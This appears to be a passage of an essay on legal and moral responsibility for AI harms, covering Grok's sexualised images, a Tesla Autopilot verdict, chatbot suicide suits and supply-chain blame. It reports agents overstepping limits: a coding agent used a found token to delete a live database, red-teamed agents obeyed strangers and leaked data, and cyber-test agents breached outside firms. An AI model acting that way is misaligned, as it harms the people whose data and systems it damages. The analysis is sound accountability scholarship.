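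The directive makes the manufacturer liable, whereas the Parliament's 2017 idea would have made the machine itself liable. It also answers part of Matthias's argument about learning machines. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can still escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict that defence.

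But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. In the hospital case, the patient who fell ill on the way to another hospital might have a claim against the developer if she could show that the agent was defective. The hospital could not use the directive to recover the cost of the ambulances. Moffatt could not have used it either, because paying too much for a flight is a purely financial loss. For such a loss, a customer would still have to rely on the reasoning in Rivers's decision that a company is responsible for what its software tells people.

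Air Canada kept control of its chatbot throughout, but it refused responsibility for the chatbot's advice until a tribunal ordered it to pay.

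## Developers who point to the user: Grok's images and a Tesla crash

Air Canada tried to avoid paying for what its chatbot had told a customer. Companies can also blame their users, as Elon Musk and his company xAI did in January 2026 after people had used its chatbot Grok to make thousands of sexualised pictures of real women and children.

### What xAI and Musk said, and what they changed

xAI develops Grok and runs the social network X, so it was both developer and deployer. Anyone on X could tag Grok's account under a photograph and ask for a change to the picture, and the result appeared publicly in reply. In late December 2025 users found that Grok would put real people into bikinis or transparent clothes. An article in Tech Policy Press cites an analysis that put the rate at about 6,700 images an hour. Fortune (2026) reported on researchers who examined images from the week up to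 1 January and found that 2 per cent showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of abusive images of children at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

xAI answered journalists with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies". One employee, Parsa Tajik, was more forthcoming. According to Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026), he thanked a user for reporting the problem and wrote that the team was looking into tighter safeguards. An apology also circulated, in which Grok regretted a picture of two young girls and said xAI was reviewing the matter. But as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out, a user had prompted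 Grok to write it. Nobody at xAI had apologised.

The company gave its first official answer on 3 January. An X user called DogeDesigner had written that the person holding a pen decides what gets written, not the pen. Musk replied, directly under that post according to Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026), that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would suffer "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X's safety account repeated this and said that it removed such material, suspended accounts permanently and worked with the police where necessary. It announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

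Tech Policy Press thinks Musk's sentence implies that Grok is a neutral tool and that all responsibility falls on its users. In the sentence itself, Musk only threatens users and doesn't claim that xAI is blameless. But the interpretation seems fair because he was replying to a post about pens, especially as the company offered nothing else that day.

Musk defended the company more directly on 14 January. Tom's Guide's *I’m not aware of it* quotes him as saying that Grok makes images only when users request them, that it refuses to produce anything illegal, and that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors. He conceded that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes do something unexpected, but said the company fixed such bugs immediately. His denial covered only naked images, while many of the pictures in the complaint showed children in bikinis or see-through clothes.

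By then the company had already begun to change the product. On 9 January it restricted image generation to paying subscribers. Nolan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* that they called this "insulting" and "not effective". Five days later X announced that it would stop Grok making sexualised images of people without their consent. *Elon Musk’s X says it will block Grok from making sexual images*, published by The Record, notes that Musk had repeatedly mocked the scandal in the meantime. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok's account on X would no longer let anyone, including paying subscribers, edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Grok would also block new images of that kind wherever they were illegal.

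It is less clear how well Grok's refusals worked. Reuters tested Grok and could not always tell why it declined a request, because it sometimes returned a generic error or a picture of somebody else. Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases.

### What regulators did

In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It could examine whether X had assessed the risk of illegal images and removed them quickly, but it had much less power over their creation. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the Online Safety Act covers pornography, search services, and services where users share content with each other. If someone makes an illegal image in the separate Grok app and doesn't share it there, Ofcom generally can't act against xAI for creating it. It is easier to act against the person who asked for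 the image, because since 6 February it has been a crime in Britain to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one.

British law was therefore stricter with the user and the platform than with the developer. The country's data protection regulator has more scope to hold the developer responsible, because it is investigating whether both X and xAI built in adequate safeguards when they used people's personal data.

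Ofcom's case was still open in the autumn. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that Ofcom planned a behavioural audit of Grok on X for February and March. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the regulator narrowed the case to illegal content on 14 October. It had found that some account holders could see pornography without proving their age, and X had fixed this at once. Ofcom has made no finding about the Grok images. If it decides that X broke the law, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

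The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which obliges very large platforms to look for risks before they cause harm. The investigation covers whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions before adding them to the platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. She was still waiting for the Commission's decision in early December 2026. The Commission had fined X €120 million a year earlier, but for other breaches, such as misleading blue checkmarks and an unreliable archive of advertisements (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026). Ireland's data protection authority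 also opened an inquiry.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January, the day X announced the new limits. Two days later he sent the company a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing the images.

### Why Grok is a poor example of a pen

Gebru and her colleagues called AI an artefact in 2023 to hold its builders accountable, but Musk's defenders used the tool comparison for the opposite purpose, to blame users. The argument is that Grok makes a picture only when somebody asks for one, and that person decides what it will show. Grok is therefore a tool, because it merely carries out its user's decisions. When a person does harm with a tool, we blame the person and not the manufacturer, so by this reasoning users are responsible for Grok's pictures and xAI isn't.

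Much of this argument is true, but it wrongly treats the user's request as the only decision that mattered. Grok did not decide to undress anyone, and a man who asks it for a naked picture of a colleague has chosen to do something vile.

xAI had also decided which requests Grok should refuse. A pen will write anything, but Grok came with published rules that took priority over all other instructions. As Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* recounts, these forbade Grok to help anyone who clearly intended to create child sexual abuse material. They also directed it to "assume good intent" when people asked for images of young women, and added that words such as "teenage" or "girl" need not mean that the person is underage.

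There is a reasonable case for a rule like that. People often call adult women girls, and a system that assumed the worst would refuse many harmless holiday pictures. But any such rule will wrongly refuse some pictures and wrongly allow others, and xAI, not the user, chose how many of each to accept. Musk relied on this control when he said that Grok would refuse illegal requests, which a pen cannot do.

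xAI also ran Grok as a service. A pen manufacturer loses sight of its product at the till, whereas xAI's computers received every request, made every picture and published it under Grok's own name. A closer comparison would be a shop that draws pictures to order and hangs each one in its window. If the shop filled its window with drawings of undressed schoolgirls, few people would accept that only the customers were to blame. The owner would know what was in the window, too. This matters because ignorance is one of the better excuses for not preventing a harm, and xAI could hardly claim it after a week in which the pictures filled its own website.

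Finally, xAI could change Grok for every user at once after selling it, whereas a pen manufacturer that discovered a fault would have to recall millions of pens. Musk implied as much when he promised to fix bugs immediately. Yet eleven days passed between his reply about consequences and the announcement that nobody could use Grok's account to put real people into revealing clothes. The company may not have been able to make Grok refuse every such request, because it is hard to train a model to recognise all the ways of asking, but it could have switched off photo editing altogether until it had a better filter.

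The general rule that makers are not responsible for misuse is doubtful even for simple objects. Since 1994, American safety rules have required manufacturers to make disposable cigarette lighters hard for small children to operate. A careless parent had usually left the lighter within a child's reach, but this was predictable, and manufacturers could cheaply reduce the harm.

The pen argument works better when a user defeats reasonable safeguards. Suppose someone breaks a forbidden picture into a dozen innocent-looking edits and combines them in other software, or downloads a model that anyone may copy and retrains it until it no longer refuses. If the developer tested for such tricks and blocked those it found, it has done most of what we could expect, and we should mainly blame the user. The argument also works when the developer can't tell a harmful use from a harmless one. For example,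 a fraudster might ask for a picture of a friendly bank clerk and put it on a fake website, and the request wouldn't reveal his purpose.

Musk's exception for adversarial hacking describes this kind of case. But according to Vergnolle, a picture and a few words were enough to get an image of an undressed child, so no hacking was needed.

Since 2 December 2026 the European Union has banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the ban covers systems sold for this purpose and those sold "without reasonable safety measures" to prevent it. The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images* adds that the ban also applies to people who use AI systems to make such material. A careless provider is therefore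 still responsible when a user is guilty too, though a provider isn't automatically guilty when somebody gets round good safeguards. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), a company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

What counts as reasonable will be harder to settle. It should depend partly on how well known the abuse was, and this abuse was widely known. The European Parliament says that up to 95 per cent of deepfakes online are pornographic images of people who did not consent. A company that released an image editor in 2025 should have expected such requests. According to internal documents that Vergnolle mentions, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of that year, when the service had tens of millions of users. She concludes that xAI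 removed its safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Some of her evidence comes from accusations in lawsuits that no court has yet tested, so xAI's motive is less certain than the weakness of its safeguards.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Grok's users mostly wanted the pictures they got. A driver who crashes has usually been careless and meant no harm, so the manufacturer can blame the driver's carelessness rather than intent.

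On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through the Florida Keys with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

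McGee admitted that he had not been watching the road. He testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had believed the car would warn him and brake if something was in front of it. He settled with the families separately, which left Tesla as the only defendant at the 2025 trial in Miami.

Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. He was speeding, and he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's speed control. The company said that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the collision and that the driver had accepted responsibility from the start. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to make them pay attention, and had encouraged them, partly through the name Autopilot, to overestimate what the system could do. They also said Tesla had lost or hidden crash data,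 which an expert they hired then recovered. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly believed the data wasn't there.

The jury blamed both of them. It set the compensation for the death and the injuries at $129 million, and found McGee 67 per cent at fault and Tesla 33 per cent. In Florida a defendant generally pays only for its own share of the fault:

- McGee's share was 67 per cent of $129 million, or $86.43 million. Tesla doesn't have to pay any of this.
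- Tesla's share was 33 per cent of $129 million, or $42.57 million.
- The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. These are meant to punish a defendant's conduct rather than to compensate anyone.
- Tesla therefore owes $242.57 million, which newspapers round to $243 million.

A user's fault does not cancel the maker's. McGee's admission did not end the case, and the jury found that Tesla had contributed to the crash even though it assigned McGee twice as much of the blame. The two findings are compatible, because the jurors could believe both that McGee should have looked up and that Tesla should have designed the car for people who sometimes don't.

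The percentages can mislead, however, because they divide the damages and so must add up to 100, while moral blame has no fixed total. If Tesla had warned its drivers more clearly, the jury might have assigned McGee 90 per cent, even though his conduct would have been no worse.

The trial judge let the verdict stand, and Tesla appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to overturn the award or at least reduce the punitive part, arguing that such large sums discourage useful innovation. They cited a Florida rule that limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. If that means Tesla's own share of the compensation, the limit is about $128 million, which would lower Tesla's total bill to about $170 million. If it means the full $129 million, the limit is $387 million, and the $200 million punitive award is already within it.

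In August, a trade association of manufacturers supported Tesla, objecting that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs answered that the jury had heard enough evidence that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla was still blaming the driver's recklessness in November (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

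The manufacturers have a point. People drove into parked cars long before Autopilot existed, and a carmaker can't be responsible for every driver who looks for a phone. Tesla's observation about the accelerator is also strong, because a driver who overrides a safety system seems to have taken charge again. But McGee evidently didn't think he had taken charge, and he thought the car would brake anyway. If he got that idea from Tesla, Tesla helped cause his recklessness and can't treat it as entirely his own doing. The appeal depends partly on whether the jury had good enough evidence that he got the idea from Tesla.

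### The moral crumple zone

Tesla was asking the jury to treat the driver as what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone collapses in a collision to protect the people inside from the force. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that a human operator can serve the same function in an automated system. When the system fails, the nearest person takes the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the reputations of the technology and the company behind it.

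One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the plane. Much of the public discussion was about their errors. Elish draws attention to the automation, which flew the aircraft nearly all the time, gave pilots little practice at flying by hand, and then returned control to them at the most difficult moment.

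In the clearest case involving AI, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator behind the wheel, was supposed to take over if the software made a mistake, but she was looking at her phone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and restarted its prediction of her path with each change. It could not recognise her as a pedestrian because she was not near a crossing. Engineers had added a one-second delay before any emergency braking to avoid false alarms, and had disabled the car's original braking system while the software was driving. Uber had recently reduced the crew of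 its test cars from two people to one.

The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly, and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' probation.

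Elish's idea is compatible with Vasquez having done something wrong, since her one task was to watch the road. The outcome is objectionable because the company had made her lapse more likely and more dangerous, yet only she faced criminal charges. Researchers had known for decades that people are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails, but Uber still left one person alone in a car to do this for hours.

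A company that relies on human supervision should therefore be able to show that the supervisor had the time, information and means to intervene, and was likely to notice the need to. Otherwise, the supervisor is there mainly to take the blame. In the hospital case, this could easily happen to the manager who told the agent to cut costs. The wholesaler might dismiss her for a careless instruction and leave the agent with the same power to cancel contracts.

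The passive form of loss of control can also help a company deny responsibility. The driver or operator gradually stops supervising, partly because the product works so well, and when it fails, the company can truthfully say that this person was supposed to be in control. McGee was in much the same position, though the Miami jury did not hold him solely responsible.

Grok's users don't fit the pattern of users taking the blame on a developer's behalf, because they directed the harm and often enjoyed it. xAI still had a weaker excuse than Tesla, because xAI could see the pictures, while Tesla could not see McGee drop his phone.

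### Chatbots and misuse

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued its developer, OpenAI. They accuse the company of selling a defective product that gave their son detailed instructions and of failing to warn them about known dangers. In its answer, which Thubron quotes in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI attributes the harm at least in part to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the chatbot. The company notes that its terms forbid users to ask for advice about suicide. It also disputes the cause, saying Adam had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11 and that people around him had ignored his appeals for help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI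 programmed it to act. The argument about cause may have some force, but the chat logs that would help to settle it are sealed. The argument about misuse is weaker. A company that forbids a use in its terms has foreseen it, and a teenager in despair is unlikely to be stopped by a clause he probably never read. OpenAI later stopped ChatGPT discussing suicide with users under 18, so it was able to do more than forbid the subject. No reported ruling has yet tested the misuse defence in the Raine case, but similar claims have multiplied. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes a California case that was consolidated with a dozen others against the company, and Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more in October.

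Claims like these are easier to win if a chatbot counts as a product, because product liability law covers unsafe design and can hold a maker responsible for misuse it should have expected. Developers would rather have courts treat chatbots as services, or their output as speech. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer became attached to one of them and killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of her case to proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the output was constitutionally protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design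 was defective, and Conway's ruling doesn't bind other courts. Her distinction between design and ideas will be difficult to apply to chatbots, because what a character says depends largely on how its makers trained it. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products nationwide. Developers would be liable for unsafe design and inadequate warnings, and could not use contract terms to escape that liability. A deployer would be liable if it substantially altered a system or deliberately misused it. A developer could still blame users, but only after showing that its own design was reasonable.

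xAI kept control of Grok while McGee had stopped exercising control of his car, and both companies put the blame on their users, although xAI did eventually change its product.

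## Responsibility split among suppliers: a deleted database and misconfigured tests

xAI and Tesla had their users to blame. When several companies supply parts of an AI system, each can also blame the others, and each may be partly right. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials. It is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. An official who signed one of twenty papers behind a disastrous policy can often say, truthfully, that the policy would have gone ahead without him.

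### Four barriers to accountability

Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to software in 1996. She argued that computers were making it harder to hold anyone accountable for harm, and described four barriers to doing so. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, explains how these barriers have changed now that so much software learns from data.

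One barrier to assigning responsibility is that many people contribute to a system, which is known as the problem of many hands. No single person at a software company makes all the decisions about a program, and most programs contain modules from other companies and depend on hardware that can also fail. Machine learning adds more people, since one team may define the task, another train the model, and a third monitor it in use. Smaller firms often start from a general-purpose model trained by a large company, which many people have already worked on.

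Bugs are another barrier, because programmers tend to treat them as natural hazards that nobody could have prevented. People also blame the computer and then stop looking for a human cause, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Finally, software companies insist on owning their programs but disclaim liability for them in terms that customers accept with a click.

Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* applies these barriers to accidents with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The manufacturer had reused faulty code from an earlier model but left out the hardware safety locks that had stopped the fault from hurting anyone. Whoever wrote the code could say that it had never injured a patient on the earlier model, and whoever removed the locks could point to the same record.

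Cooper and colleagues think that the excuse about bugs has become more plausible since 1996, because some errors are inherent in machine learning. A program that detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy will make about 60 mistakes among 1,000 patients. If one of those patients complains about a missed tumour, the developer can call the mistake a bug, or say that the program is performing exactly as promised. But even if the mistake is a statistical error, people still decided that 94 per cent was good enough and whether a doctor would check the results.

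They don't think the barriers are insurmountable. Computer scientists could have dismissed unfair discrimination by algorithms as an unavoidable feature of the data, but many tried to correct it.

### How developers see their own part

Programmers divide software into modules so that people can use each part without knowing how it works inside. This makes large projects possible, but it can also affect what programmers think they have to care about. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who worked on AI, including employees of eight companies, university researchers and volunteers on open-source projects. Most of them readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they almost always thought that preventing it was someone else's job, at another point in the supply chain.

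Those furthest from the final product felt this most strongly. One compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment that a customer then uses to make gun barrels. He didn't see how he could stop the harm, since he hadn't made the gun.

An engineer in the middle of the supply chain built a machine translation demonstration from open-source parts. He didn't take full responsibility for the framework because other people had written it, and he didn't try to correct biased translations because he expected the client to do that before using the system. A technical lead who worked close to the client also left some responsibility to others. His company made virtual reality software for the defence industry, and he was glad that programme managers dealt with customers because this let him ignore some social questions.

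Plans to grow make this problem worse. One participant knew all his current clients and believed that none of them did anything harmful, but he expected to lose track of them once he had 10,000. Because the company was trying to grow, its future ignorance would be partly deliberate.

The interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, because Widder and Nafus found participants partly through existing contacts, and all but one were men. Still, the attitudes don't seem limited to one job, since people at very different points in the supply chain gave much the same answer.

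The participants were not indifferent either. A client asked one team for "object tracking" in a garment factory. A woman on the team watched the client's videos and saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised that the system would report them as doing nothing whenever they rested. Her team gave the project a low priority until the client went away. The team avoided building the system only because she had looked at the data, and the client was still free to hire a team with fewer qualms.

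Widder and Nafus borrow the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's idea of "located accountability". It starts from the working relationships that people already have or could easily form, rather than asking every programmer to foresee every use of her code, which would be unreasonable. For example, one company let people download its framework either openly or by registering an email address. A participant preferred registration because the company then knew who its users were. This was good for business and would also let the company warn users about a danger.

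Griffin, Green and Welie (2025) are less forgiving in *Excuses, excuses*. Their philosophical argument reinterprets earlier studies of developers and uses no new interviews. They argue that it is morally unjustifiable for developers to be central to the business of AI but marginal as moral agents. They draw on Alasdair MacIntyre, among other philosophers. MacIntyre described a railway official who scheduled trains conscientiously and had learned not to ask what they carried. The trains were taking people to extermination camps, and MacIntyre thought the official was responsible for not having asked.

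According to *Excuses, excuses*, the studies show that developers feel responsible for more than their role but lack a professional community that would scrutinise their choices. Griffin, who also interviewed more than 40 developers for her doctorate, says in Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects* that programmers compartmentalise but, in her experience, realise they have ethical agency.

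These studies give individual programmers a better excuse than their employers. An engineer may truthfully say that she saw only her own module, but her company can't, because it divided the system into modules and could have paid someone to look at the whole. When the modules belong to different companies, however, there may be no one in that position.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On a Friday in late April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The agent was a coding assistant from Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task on a test copy of the system when a credential didn't match, and it tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

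To do this, the agent used a token (a string of characters that works like a password) that it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that the company had not realised the token also allowed deletions. The volume contained the recent backups as well as the live data, so deleting it erased both.

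According to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*, PocketOS had to rely on a three-month-old backup, and rental firms started the weekend without their reservations. Railway later restored the lost data from off-site copies.

Four companies had made decisions that led to the loss.

| Company | What it decided | What might have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|
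| **Anthropic** (model developer) | How to train the model to behave when it meets an obstacle | Training it more reliably to ask before deleting anything |
| **Cursor** (agent vendor) | Which commands the agent could run without approval | Requiring a person to approve deletions |
| **Railway** (cloud host) | What a token could do, where to keep backups and how to handle a command to delete | Waiting a few days before erasing a volume |
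| **PocketOS** (customer) | Where to keep its tokens and how often to make separate backups | Copying the database to another host every night |

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, mostly blamed his suppliers, Cursor and Railway. He also accused the industry of marketing AI safety faster than it delivers it. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes his phrase "systemic failures". Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied publicly and helped restore data within an hour of joining the discussion, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026).

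The agent wrote the confession in Crane's title. The Verge advises caution about the details because some come from the chatbot's own account. A language model asked to explain a mistake will write a plausible explanation, but it may not give the real cause. Like Grok's apology, the confession was no substitute for an answer from the companies involved.

Railway could probably have prevented the loss at the lowest cost. A delay before erasure protects every customer, whether the command comes from an AI agent, a tired employee or a thief. If the delay had cost $100,000 to build and Railway had 50,000 customers, that would be $2 per customer. Railway evidently could keep copies of deleted data, since it later restored the data. The cheapest precaution PocketOS could have taken was a separate nightly backup, which is old advice unrelated to AI.

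Better training is the least certain remedy. If Anthropic reduced the rate of unwanted deletions from one in 10,000 tasks to one in 100,000, there would still be about ten deletions in a million tasks. That is a good reason for Anthropic to keep improving the model and for everyone else not to rely on the model to avoid unwanted deletions.

Railway had the easiest remedy, but that doesn't make it the only company at fault. Any one of these precautions could have prevented the loss, so each omission was necessary for it. Each company may excuse itself by pointing out that another could have prevented the loss, but none of the four could say that its own decision made no difference, as Thompson's official could say of his signature. Many people contributed to the loss, but it isn't especially hard to see what each of them did.

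### Agents that took orders from strangers

The PocketOS agent worked for only one customer. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when several people can give an agent instructions. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, the program that deleted Yue's email, and gave them email accounts, a chat service and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Each agent had an owner, who acted as both deployer and user. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

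In one of the eleven main cases, a researcher sent a made-up password to Ash, an agent she did not own, and asked it to keep the password secret. She then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting single messages. When she kept pressing, it offered to reset its whole email setup, and did so after she approved twice. Its owner had to reinstall the software. The reset did not protect the secret, because the email Ash reported deleting was still in the mailbox on the email provider's server.

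Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault. They consider the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the framework's developers who gave the agent unrestricted access to commands, and the company whose training produced a model that gave in to pressure. They leave the question open.

Their description of the experiment lists unrestricted access to commands among the choices they made for the project, so the deployers bear more of the responsibility for that access than the question suggests. In a real attack, the person who made the request would be the most obvious person to blame, but she might be anonymous and far away. The owner would then have to ask why the agent obeyed strangers at all.

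The agents often complied with requests from people who weren't their owners. One gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Another refused to reveal a social security number when asked for it directly, but disclosed it when asked for the whole email that contained it. Telling an agent who its owner is doesn't solve this, because a language model receives its owner's instructions, a stranger's requests and the contents of an email as one stream of text, and can't reliably check who wrote what. The owner therefore has less control than he thinks, and the developers of the model and the framework are better placed to know this.

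It can also be hard to divide responsibility between a model's developer and its deployer. In one case, two agents, Doug and Mira, ran on the same Claude model and had the same owner. When a researcher asked each of them to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. Mira later said it had trusted the researcher because of their earlier conversation about research. That explanation may be no more reliable than the PocketOS agent's, but the different outcomes suggest that knowing the model and the owner was not enough to predict what an agent would do.

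Influence can also spread between agents. After a researcher planted a document of rules in one agent's memory, the agent shared the link to it with a second agent without being told to. If the second agent had harmed someone, its owner might never have heard of the person who wrote the rules.

The experiment does not measure how often agents fail in ordinary use, since the participants were trying to break them and needed only one success. Some attempts failed, as when an agent repeatedly refused to forge the sender's address on an email. But Shapira and colleagues could reconstruct most of these incidents step by step because they had kept the conversations. That supports Cooper and colleagues' view that tracing a harm through the many people involved is a solvable technical problem. A log can show who did what, but people still have to decide what each party owed the others.

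### Cyber tests that reached real companies

Developers can also deploy agents themselves. They test how well their models can break into computers, and in 2026 some of these tests led to intrusions into outside computers. Anthropic disclosed such intrusions on 30 July, Meta on 5 August and Google in September, around the time that OpenAI was explaining its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

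A model in such a test is supposed to attack, so whoever runs the test relies heavily on the barrier between the practice targets and the internet. Calling the barrier "misconfigured" is a modern version of the excuse about bugs, because it describes the fault without identifying who set the barrier up or who should have checked it. The description may well be accurate, and a company that discloses the mistake has already accepted part of its duty to explain. But a fuller explanation would cover why nobody noticed sooner, since Anthropic's incidents dated back to April.

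Meta attributed its incident to Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models. This explanation at least identifies someone, but it also shifts the question of responsibility to another company, as companies in other industries have long done. In an article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder recalls that Nike at first disavowed conditions in the factories that made its shoes because subcontractors ran them. He writes that OpenAI similarly disavowed the low pay of workers who filtered disturbing text for ChatGPT.

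Irregular may have made the mistake, but Meta chose the contractor, supplied the model, and could have asked before the test for proof that the environment was closed. Specialists often know more about safe testing than their clients do, and a client that interferes may make things worse. A company can therefore delegate the work of preventing harm, but it still has a duty to make sure somebody does it. Similarly, under American law, a company that hires a contractor for inherently dangerous work, such as blasting, can be liable for the contractor's negligence. It seems reasonable to apply the same rule to setting a capable model to attack computers.

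Anthropic also announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. A pause prevents further intrusions while it is in place, but a lasting improvement would depend on someone independent of a test's designers checking that the test can't reach the internet and having the authority to cancel it.

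### What contracts can and cannot move

Companies in a supply chain usually agree in advance who will pay if something goes wrong. Suppose the terms for the agent in the hospital case make the wholesaler solely responsible for everything the agent does. If the wholesaler loses money because of the cancellation, it will have difficulty recovering any of it from the developer.

The hospital never agreed to those terms, so they don't stop it from suing the developer. Suppose it sues and a court awards it $300,000. If the terms also contain an indemnity, meaning a promise to cover the developer's losses, the wholesaler must reimburse the developer. The hospital still gets its money, but the developer ends up paying nothing and has less reason to add a confirmation step. If the wholesaler has gone bankrupt, the developer bears the cost. A contract can change who finally pays, but not who built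 the agent or knew about its faults.

A reasonable argument for such clauses is that a developer with a million customers can't see what each of them connects to its agent, while the wholesaler knows which of its contracts matter. If the developer had to insure against everything, careful customers would pay for the mistakes of careless ones. This justifies making the wholesaler responsible for the permissions it grants, but not for a fault in the model that it had no means of discovering.

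Small customers can rarely negotiate a provider's terms. A reviewer for Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, summarises research that found algorithmic supply chains consolidating around a few important providers, and warns that some of these may become "too big to fail". A customer who objects to one provider's terms may then have few alternatives.

American courts have begun to consider whether a supplier can be directly liable to people who never dealt with it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen job applicants. He had applied for more than a hundred jobs through the software, and every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

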